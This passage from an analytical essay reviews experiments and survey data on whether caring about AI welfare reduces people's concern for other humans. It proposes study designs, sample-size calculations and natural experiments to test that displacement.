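| 651 | AI therapist | Program that summarizes surveys | Less humanity attributed to people | 0.21 |
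| 280 | AI that can "feel" emotions | AI that can't | People rated 78 out of 100 for humanness, compared with 83 | 0.27 |
| 331 | Assistant that responds to customers' moods | Assistant that summarizes their details | Human operator rated 84 out of 100, compared with 88 | 0.23 |

The harsh conditions in the first experiment included replacing factory workers' meals with shakes and housing the workers in tiny capsule rooms. In the third experiment, a medical AI that seemed clever but not emotional had no detectable effect on how participants saw people.

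The last two experiments included choices with real consequences. In the fourth, participants read about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses and then chose between an Amazon and a Costco gift card for a chance to win one. Among those who had read about the emotional AI, 65 percent chose Amazon, compared with 52 percent of the others. In the fifth, participants could donate a 25-cent bonus to support the mental health of customer service workers. About 37 percent of those who had read about the emotional assistant donated, compared with 50 percent of the others.

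These results deserve serious attention, especially since Kim and McGill registered their plans in advance. But the effects are small, and the researchers measured them within minutes. All five studies also found statistically significant results, which would happen only about one time in seven with studies of these sizes if the true effects matched the estimates. The true effects may therefore be smaller.

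The fourth experiment has two further problems. The article about unemotional AI told readers that machines lack human empathy and intuition, which may have raised their opinion of people. If so, the other article may not have lowered it. An enthusiastic article about AI could also make a technology company's gift card more attractive. The third experiment avoids the first problem because its survey program didn't praise humans in this way, but it measured only attitudes.

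Other research suggests that people can raise their view of machines without lowering their view of humans. *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, 2024) found that after exposure to language models, people rated their own minds more highly but thought mental abilities were less unique to humans.

### Whether habits with machines carry over to people

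How people treat machines might also affect how they treat each other. Guingrich and Graziano (2024), in *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence*, argue that someone who sees a conscious mind in a chatbot will respond to it partly as she would to a person. They compare two possible results. Shouting at a chatbot might release her anger, so that she shouts less at her family (relief), or it might get her used to shouting, so that she does it more (practice).

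They think the evidence favors the view that how people treat machines is practice for how they treat other people. In one study they cite, researchers followed 18 families with voice assistants for an average of 58 weeks and found that children's loud commands to the device carried over into how they spoke to friends and relatives. The study had no comparison group of similar families without an assistant, so it is hard to know how much the children would have shouted anyway.

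Guingrich and Graziano conclude that moral protection for AI is worth considering even if no AI is conscious, because it could protect people from the habits that abuse creates. By this argument, Anthropic's rule against cruelty to its models might make users slightly kinder to each other. But the evidence on kindness is mixed. In a game experiment they describe, people who thought a helpful partner was human were later more generous to a stranger, while those who thought the partner was a computer gave less.

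Guingrich and Graziano (2025) tested the effects of a companion chatbot more directly in a randomized trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games. Chatting had no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships. People who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships, but this measure did not distinguish helpful effects from harmful ones. Those people had also wanted company more to begin with.

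Working with AI can make people harsher toward others, even when they neither befriend nor abuse it. *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (Tey, Mazar and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 1,261 participants. People who had just worked with an AI rated another person's work more negatively than people who thought they had worked with a human. This effect comes from using AI at all, so it gives no reason to expect that caring about AI would make people harsher.

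### Seeing a machine as humanlike and caring about it

None of Kim and McGill's five experiments tested concern for a machine's welfare. Participants hardly believed the robot had feelings. Even those who had watched it dance rated its emotional capacity at an average of 1.8 on a scale from one to seven.

People can also care about a machine without believing it has feelings. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) describes participants who were reluctant to harm an AI because they thought doing so was "just wrong" or a sign of bad character. A user who refuses to insult a chatbot out of self-respect has no reason to think less of people. The paper also raises the opposite possibility, that people could believe an AI is sentient and still not care about it.

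Concern for people and concern for machines often go together in practice. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, showed 201 people videos of someone mistreating a spider-like, two-legged or humanoid robot, and found that whether people extended moral concern to a robot depended on how humanlike it seemed. In *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025), participants who read that robots did hazardous work were less concerned about them (*d* = 0.57), partly because they thought the robots understood harm less well. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) cites several studies in which emphasizing an AI's human qualities increased concern for it.

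Campaigners for AI welfare may therefore be tempted to present AI systems as much like people, which is the impression that lowered participants' view of humans. They might avoid that effect by stressing how AI systems differ from people. When Kim and McGill told participants that the dancing robot also had X-ray and infrared vision, the effect reversed, and people who had seen it dance attributed more humanity to others than people who had seen it do parkour (*d* = 0.37). But if concern depends on a machine seeming human, a campaign that stresses the differences may win fewer supporters.

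## What would show that AI welfare displaces concern for people

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether concern for AI welfare takes money, attention or sympathy away from people. Research on moral concern for AI is still "relatively sparse", according to *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*. Kim and McGill studied machines that seem to have feelings, and Hoes and Gilardi studied warnings of extinction from AI, but neither pair tested whether people who start to care about AI systems then do less for other people.

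A few other studies come close to testing this. Ladak and colleagues developed a scale for "substratism", the tendency to value AI systems less because they aren't biological. People's scores predicted whether they put humans before AIs in charity decisions, according to Digital Minds Newsletter's *Functional emotions and the Pope's encyclical on AI*. But those decisions made humans and AIs compete, so they don't show whether someone who came to care more about AI would give less to people. She might support AI welfare with money she would otherwise have spent on herself.

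*Moral Concern for AI* measured concern with real money. In each round of a three-round game, participants could earn a small bonus by harming OpenAI's GPT-4o, which then vividly simulated suffering. They harmed it in only 1.4 rounds on average, although they generally doubted that AIs can suffer. Sparing the AI cost participants money, but no other person lost anything. Researchers could use the game to test displacement by letting participants share their earnings with a food bank afterwards, and comparing their donations with those of people who had played a version without the suffering.

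Other experiments concern how AI treats people. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* describes research in which people who had dealt with an unfair algorithm were later less willing to punish an unfair person. This isn't evidence about AI welfare either, because the participants had no reason to feel sorry for the algorithm.

### Six separate claims

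The complaint that AI welfare distracts from people combines at least six claims, and evidence for one of them may say nothing about the others:

| What people might lose | Likely losers | Data that could show a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Donations | Groups that help data workers or campaign against biased algorithms | Foundations' grants and individual donors' gifts over several years |
| Research staff | Research on fairness, privacy and safety | Job histories and publications of people who move into AI welfare |
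| Official time | Bills and inspections meant to protect workers, children and consumers from AI | Committee hours, agenda items and regulators' staffing |
| News coverage | Stories about data workers, biased software and injured users | Articles by each reporter and outlet |
| Public sympathy | Refugees, data workers and others who depend on strangers | Repeated surveys of the same people, with real donations |
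| Company accountability | People harmed by AI systems | Court rulings, refused audits and terms of liability |

Even counting donations to AI welfare is difficult. Weinberg (2026), in *New Philosophy of AI Initiatives*, reports that the foundation Good Ventures gave $5.3 million for a new research group at the London School of Economics. The group will mainly study the effects of very advanced AI, but it will also consider how to weigh the interests of humans, animals and perhaps artificial beings. Researchers would find a large increase in AI welfare funding if they counted the whole gift, and no increase if they excluded it. They could instead count a portion of the gift that matches the share of the group's work spent on AI welfare, as long as they choose this rule before checking which causes lost funding.

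AI welfare may displace concern for animals rather than concern for people. In 2025, an organization called AI for Animals renamed itself Sentient Futures and took on digital minds as well, according to Digital Minds Newsletter's *Digital Minds in 2025*. If its staff now spend less time on another cause as a result, that cause is probably animals.

The same problem arises with research staff. The Artificial Consciousness Initiative, a three-year project begun at the University of Toronto in fall 2026, includes philosophers who work on well-being, the nature of pain and population ethics. If they write more about AI, they may write fewer papers on those subjects, but research on data workers wouldn't lose anyone.

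Researchers could study applicants for funding to find out what people would have done if they hadn't worked on AI welfare. Longview Philanthropy, which supports the Toronto project, offers fellowships to people who want to work on digital minds (*New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview*, 2026). If Longview shared its scores, researchers could compare applicants who narrowly won with those who narrowly missed. The two groups should be similar, so the careers of those who missed would show roughly what the winners would have done without the fellowship. If many of those who missed went to work on algorithmic bias, the fellowships probably took people from that field.

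Governments have so far spent little time on AI welfare. The MIT AI Risk Initiative used an AI model to rate about 1,000 governance documents, mostly American, by the risks they cover, and AI welfare and rights was among the least covered subjects. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, explains that the team chose the model after comparing five models with six human reviewers on only six documents. The ratings are therefore rough, and they tended to overstate coverage. They also miss anything after the March 23, 2026 snapshot they are based on. But AI welfare hardly appears in these documents, so it can't have displaced much else in them.

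Public sympathy is a harder case for critics, because sympathy for AI has fallen. Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) compares five national surveys, each of between 1,099 and 1,344 American adults:

| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentient AIs deserve respect | 75% | 64% |
| Support for welfare standards to protect sentient AIs | 59% | 51% |
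| Some current AIs are sentient | 18% | 17% |

The declines in the first two rows are too large to be due to chance. With samples of this size, the 95 percent confidence interval for the fall in respect runs from roughly 7 to 15 points. Over the same five years, Americans became more worried that AI would harm themselves, other Americans and future people.

Janet Pauketat, who led the surveys, thinks this worry may have "drastic consequences" for how people treat advanced AI. If she is right, concern for people may be reducing concern for AI, the reverse of what critics fear. The surveys can't establish this because they only show the two trends side by side. There could also be a minority, not visible in the averages, who care much more about AI than they did in 2021, and a critic could still look for displacement among them.

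For company accountability, one clear case could be stronger evidence than many survey answers. *The Wrong Balance in AI*, by the Australian think tank Per Capita, contrasts a measure that Anthropic took to protect Claude with internal Meta documents that allowed the company's chatbots to flirt with children. But Anthropic and Meta are different companies, so the contrast doesn't show that protecting Claude left any child worse off. A better case would be a company that refused an outside audit because the tests might distress its model, and then turned out to be hiding a fault.

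A loss of accountability could also have a cause unrelated to AI welfare. Digital Minds Newsletter reports that in 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed a new kind of corporation with legal personhood, run by AI agents. Critics warned of "programmed impunity". If people harmed by such a corporation couldn't get compensation, they would lose something important, but the cause would be a policy of light taxes and no regulation rather than sympathy for AI.

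### What critics need to find

Suppose a critic says that newspapers neglect data workers because of AI welfare. To show that this harms people, the critic needs six findings. The order matters because each finding builds on the ones before it:

1. A named resource, in this case newspaper articles. Without one, the critic can respond to evidence about articles by talking about money, and no result could ever prove the claim wrong.
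2. A rise that AI welfare caused. If newspapers published no more about AI welfare than before, data workers must have lost coverage for some other reason.
3. A loss to a named human cause, compared with a credible estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Suppose articles about data workers fell from 40 to 30 a year at newspapers that took up AI welfare and stayed at 40 at similar newspapers that didn't. Without a comparison like this, the new articles might have replaced reviews of headphones, and the conclusion that people lost coverage fails.
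4. A loss larger than any gains elsewhere. If the debate over AI welfare also led to 15 more articles about users harmed by chatbots, data workers lost ten articles, but coverage of people harmed by AI rose by five. The critic could still say that data workers lost out, but not that people in general did.
5. Persistence. If the newspapers publish the missing ten articles the next spring, the critic has found a delay, not a lasting loss.
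6. An effect on people's lives. For example, companies might have raised data workers' pay more slowly because fewer reporters were asking about it. Without evidence of this kind, the critic has shown that workers lost coverage but not that any of them is worse off.

The first three findings are enough to establish displacement. The critic also needs the other three to argue that people as a whole are worse off and stay that way. Casilli names a resource and who loses it, but he makes no comparison, so he doesn't establish the third finding. Even all six would not settle whether the work on AI welfare was worth what people lost, since that also depends on whether AI systems can benefit from it.

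### What defenders need to find

Defenders of AI welfare who say that it takes nothing from people also need evidence, namely an estimate with a confidence interval narrow enough to exclude any loss that would matter. Critics' lack of evidence is not enough to support the defenders' claim.

How high a substitution rate would have to be to matter is a question of values, and researchers should settle it before they see the results. Suppose they decide that a rate of 0.10 would be serious. They follow donors who gave a total of $1 million to AI welfare groups, and estimate that these donors gave $20,000 less to charities for people as a result. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of $150,000 to a gain of $110,000. The estimated rate is only 0.02, but the interval includes rates up to 0.15, so the defender hasn't ruled out a serious loss. She would need more donors, or better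 records of what they gave before.

When a new cause is small, defenders also need to state the interval as dollars lost by other causes for each dollar the new cause gains. Americans gave $99.50 billion to human services in 2025, according to Giving USA. Suppose a study found that AI welfare had no effect on this total, with an interval of 0.1 percent, or about $100 million, on either side. If AI welfare groups had received $10 million, the study couldn't exclude a loss to human services ten times as large as the groups' whole income.

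Anyone claiming that AI welfare displaces concern for people would also need a separate finding for each resource, and for the few groups most likely to lose, such as those that work with data workers.

### A hypothetical $10 million

To see how large the losses might be, suppose AI welfare groups receive $10 million in new donations in a year. This figure is invented. Longview expects typical grants for digital minds to range from $50,000 to $2 million, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Longview Philanthropy Opens Applications for Digital Minds Research, AI Ethics Grants*, so $10 million would pay for five of the largest typical grants or 200 of the smallest.

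The table applies substitution rates from research on other causes:

| Source of the rate | Loss for each dollar gained | Loss from $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit in Deryugina and Marx's 2020 working paper on tornadoes | 16 cents | $1.6 million |
| *Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?*, as published | 33 cents | $3.3 million |
| The same research with its arithmetic corrected | 74 cents | $7.4 million |

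These rates may not apply to AI welfare. The 16 percent figure is an unreliable upper limit, and the other two describe how political advertising affected gifts to disaster relief. In both cases the donors were mostly ordinary households responding to a disaster or an election that would soon be over.

AI welfare has a different kind of donor. Digital Minds Newsletter describes the first large funding call for this work, in 2025, as a collaboration between Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures and The Navigation Fund. If a funder like these had a fixed budget, it would have to take the whole $10 million from its other grants. The founder of an AI company might instead sell shares to pay for it that she would otherwise have kept. Other causes could therefore lose anywhere from nothing to the full $10 million without contradicting either study.

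Some of the loss might not affect people. If a foundation paid for AI welfare research by cutting $3.3 million from grants for farm animals, the rate would still be 33 cents, but causes that help people would lose nothing.

National giving totals can't show displacement, because total giving stays the same when donors move money from one charity to another. Figures for each type of charity could show it in principle, but a loss of $1.6 million or $3.3 million is too small to detect in them. Giving USA publishes its figures to the nearest $10 million, and $1.6 million is less than 0.002 percent of what Americans give to human services.

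The figures also change later, and final estimates usually take two or three years. Giving USA's *U.S. charitable giving grew to $592.50 billion in 2024* (2025) gave the first estimate for that year. A year later, Giving USA put the 2025 total at $617.20 billion and called this a rise of 5.7 percent, which implies that it had lowered the 2024 figure to about $584 billion. That revision was about 2,500 times as large as a $3.3 million loss.

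The money could still be very important to the groups that lost it. The Ford Foundation's 2023 grant to the Algorithmic Justice League was about $440,000 a year, so $1.6 million would fund a grant of that size for more than three and a half years. Researchers would be much more likely to find the loss in the accounts of a few dozen small organizations than in any national total.

### A survey with a donation choice

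A randomized survey could test whether hearing about AI welfare makes people less willing to help other people. Researchers would randomly assign each participant to read one of three news articles of the same length:

- an article arguing that some AI systems may deserve protection from suffering
- an article about using AI to forecast the weather
- an article arguing that farmed shrimp may deserve protection from suffering

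The weather article would show how people behave after reading about AI in general. The shrimp article would help show whether any loss comes from AI welfare or from hearing about any new cause.

Participants would then make a decision about real money. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) has a suitable method. Its participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize to keep and how much to give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Only winners' decisions cost the researchers money, so a survey can offer a large prize to thousands of people. There is also a precedent for including a machine among the recipients. In *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom compared people's choices about donating to a human boy and to a humanoid robot.

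In the new survey, half of each group could share the prize only with a charity for people, while the other half could also give to an AI welfare charity. If, in the first half, those who had read about AI welfare gave less than those who hadn't, the article would have weakened their wish to help people, since they had no AI charity to give to. Comparing the two halves would show how much of the money given to the AI charity would otherwise have gone to the charity for people and how much participants would have kept.

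A test of displacement must let participants keep money. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups decided how to divide donations among three charities at a time. This is a good way to learn which charities people prefer, but it forces a trade-off between them.

Researchers would also have to check that the article about AI welfare made readers care more about AI. If it didn't, finding no drop in their concern for people would not be evidence against displacement. Presenting AI as sentient may help, since Digital Minds Newsletter reports that Sentience Institute research found this increases moral concern more than presenting AI as autonomous.

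The choice of participants also matters. In 2024, researchers at the Sentience Institute put the same questions to a national sample and to people from Prolific, a website that recruits study participants. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that the two groups' answers differed substantially. A survey that used only Prolific might therefore give the wrong answer about the country as a whole.

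### How many people the survey needs

The number of people needed in each group depends on the smallest effect that researchers want to detect:

*n* = 15.7 ÷ *d*²

*d* is the standardized effect size. If the true effect is *d*, the sample size from this formula gives the researchers an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant result at the 5 percent level. The 15.7 comes from 2 × (1.960 + 0.842)², where 1.960 is the usual cutoff for significance at that level and 0.842 corresponds to the 80 percent chance.

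| Smallest effect to detect (*d*) | People per group | Total for two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 393 | 786 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 3,140 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 12,560 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. If the Sentience Institute had split its entire 2026 survey sample into two equal groups, it could have reliably detected only effects of about 0.15 or more. Hoes and Gilardi's largest experiment, with 4,800 people in four groups, could detect effects of about 0.11.

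Even an effect of 0.05 standard deviations could matter. Suppose participants would normally give the charity for people £40 of their £97, with a standard deviation of £35. The charity would then lose £1.75 per participant. If the AI welfare group receives an average of £5, the substitution rate is 1.75 ÷ 5, or 0.35. About a third of the AI welfare group's money would have otherwise gone to the charity for people, and a survey with 1,570 people per group would probably fail to detect the effect.

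Defenders would need even larger samples. If the survey had 6,280 people per group and found no difference, the 95 percent confidence interval would still extend about £1.22 on either side of zero, so substitution rates up to about 0.24 would remain possible. To exclude rates above 0.16, researchers would need close to 15,000 people per group.

They could reduce these numbers by recording how much each participant gave in an earlier lottery. If gifts in the two lotteries had a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first gift would roughly halve the number of participants needed. A third lottery a month later would show whether any loss lasted, though some participants would have dropped out by then.

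### Before and after an announcement

The survey would show how people respond to one article, but not what donors, reporters and officials do over months. To study that, researchers could compare what these groups did before and after an event that drew attention to AI welfare. They could use Anthropic's launch of its model welfare program in April 2025 or its announcement that August that some of its models could end abusive conversations, both reported by the Center for Reducing Suffering. They could also use Suleyman's latest warning against such programs, published on September 16, 2026.

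The dates alone aren't enough, because the Meta documents about chatbots flirting with children also became public in August 2025. Coverage of harm to children probably rose as a result, which could hide any drop caused by Anthropic's announcement. Researchers therefore need an unaffected group for comparison.

A dispute in the fall of 2026 could help test whether AI welfare displaces news coverage of harm to people. In late September, a user of the code-sharing website GitHub published an "AI torture chamber", which steered small AI models toward language about pain. Critics demanded that GitHub remove it, and some reportedly sent its creator death threats (Salvaggio, 2026, *What the ‘AI Torture Chamber’ Debate Got Wrong About the Research*). The timing of the dispute had nothing to do with data workers or biased software. Researchers could count what each technology reporter wrote on those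 two subjects in the two months before the dispute and the two months after it. If reporters who covered the dispute cut back on those subjects more than reporters who ignored it, the dispute probably displaced some of that coverage.

Researchers could test whether AI welfare displaces official time by comparing American states. Legislators in Ohio, South Carolina and Washington introduced bills in 2025 to ban legal personhood for AI. Tennessee has since passed such a law, and a similar bill passed Missouri's Senate in 2026 but failed in its House. Suppose committees in states with personhood bills spent 20 hours a year on AI's harm to people before the bills and 26 hours afterwards, while the figure in similar states without such bills rose from 20 to 29. The bills would then have displaced three hours of work on harm to people, even though committees spent more time on it than before. If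 committees spent four hours on the bills, the substitution rate would be three divided by four, or 0.75.

States that take up personhood bills may be more interested in AI generally. Their committees would then spend more time on every AI question, which would hide any displacement. Researchers should check whether states with and without these bills were already following different trends. They should also repeat the analysis as if the bills had been taken up a year or two earlier. If they find a similar effect at those false dates, they shouldn't trust the original result.

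The time legislators spent on these bills is also hard to classify, because the sponsors want to prevent AI rights. It still counts as time taken up by AI welfare if legislators acted only because other people had started to argue for AI rights. But supporters of the Tennessee law also mentioned harm from chatbots, and time spent on that problem is arguably time spent on people. Researchers would have to read the hearing transcripts to decide how to count it.

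Donors are the hardest group to compare, because those who choose to support AI welfare may differ from other donors in ways that also affect the rest of their giving. A fund could avoid this problem by inviting a randomly chosen half of its members to support AI welfare, then tracking all gifts from both halves for two years. The Charities Aid Foundation could run this test using its daily records, without asking donors to report anything.
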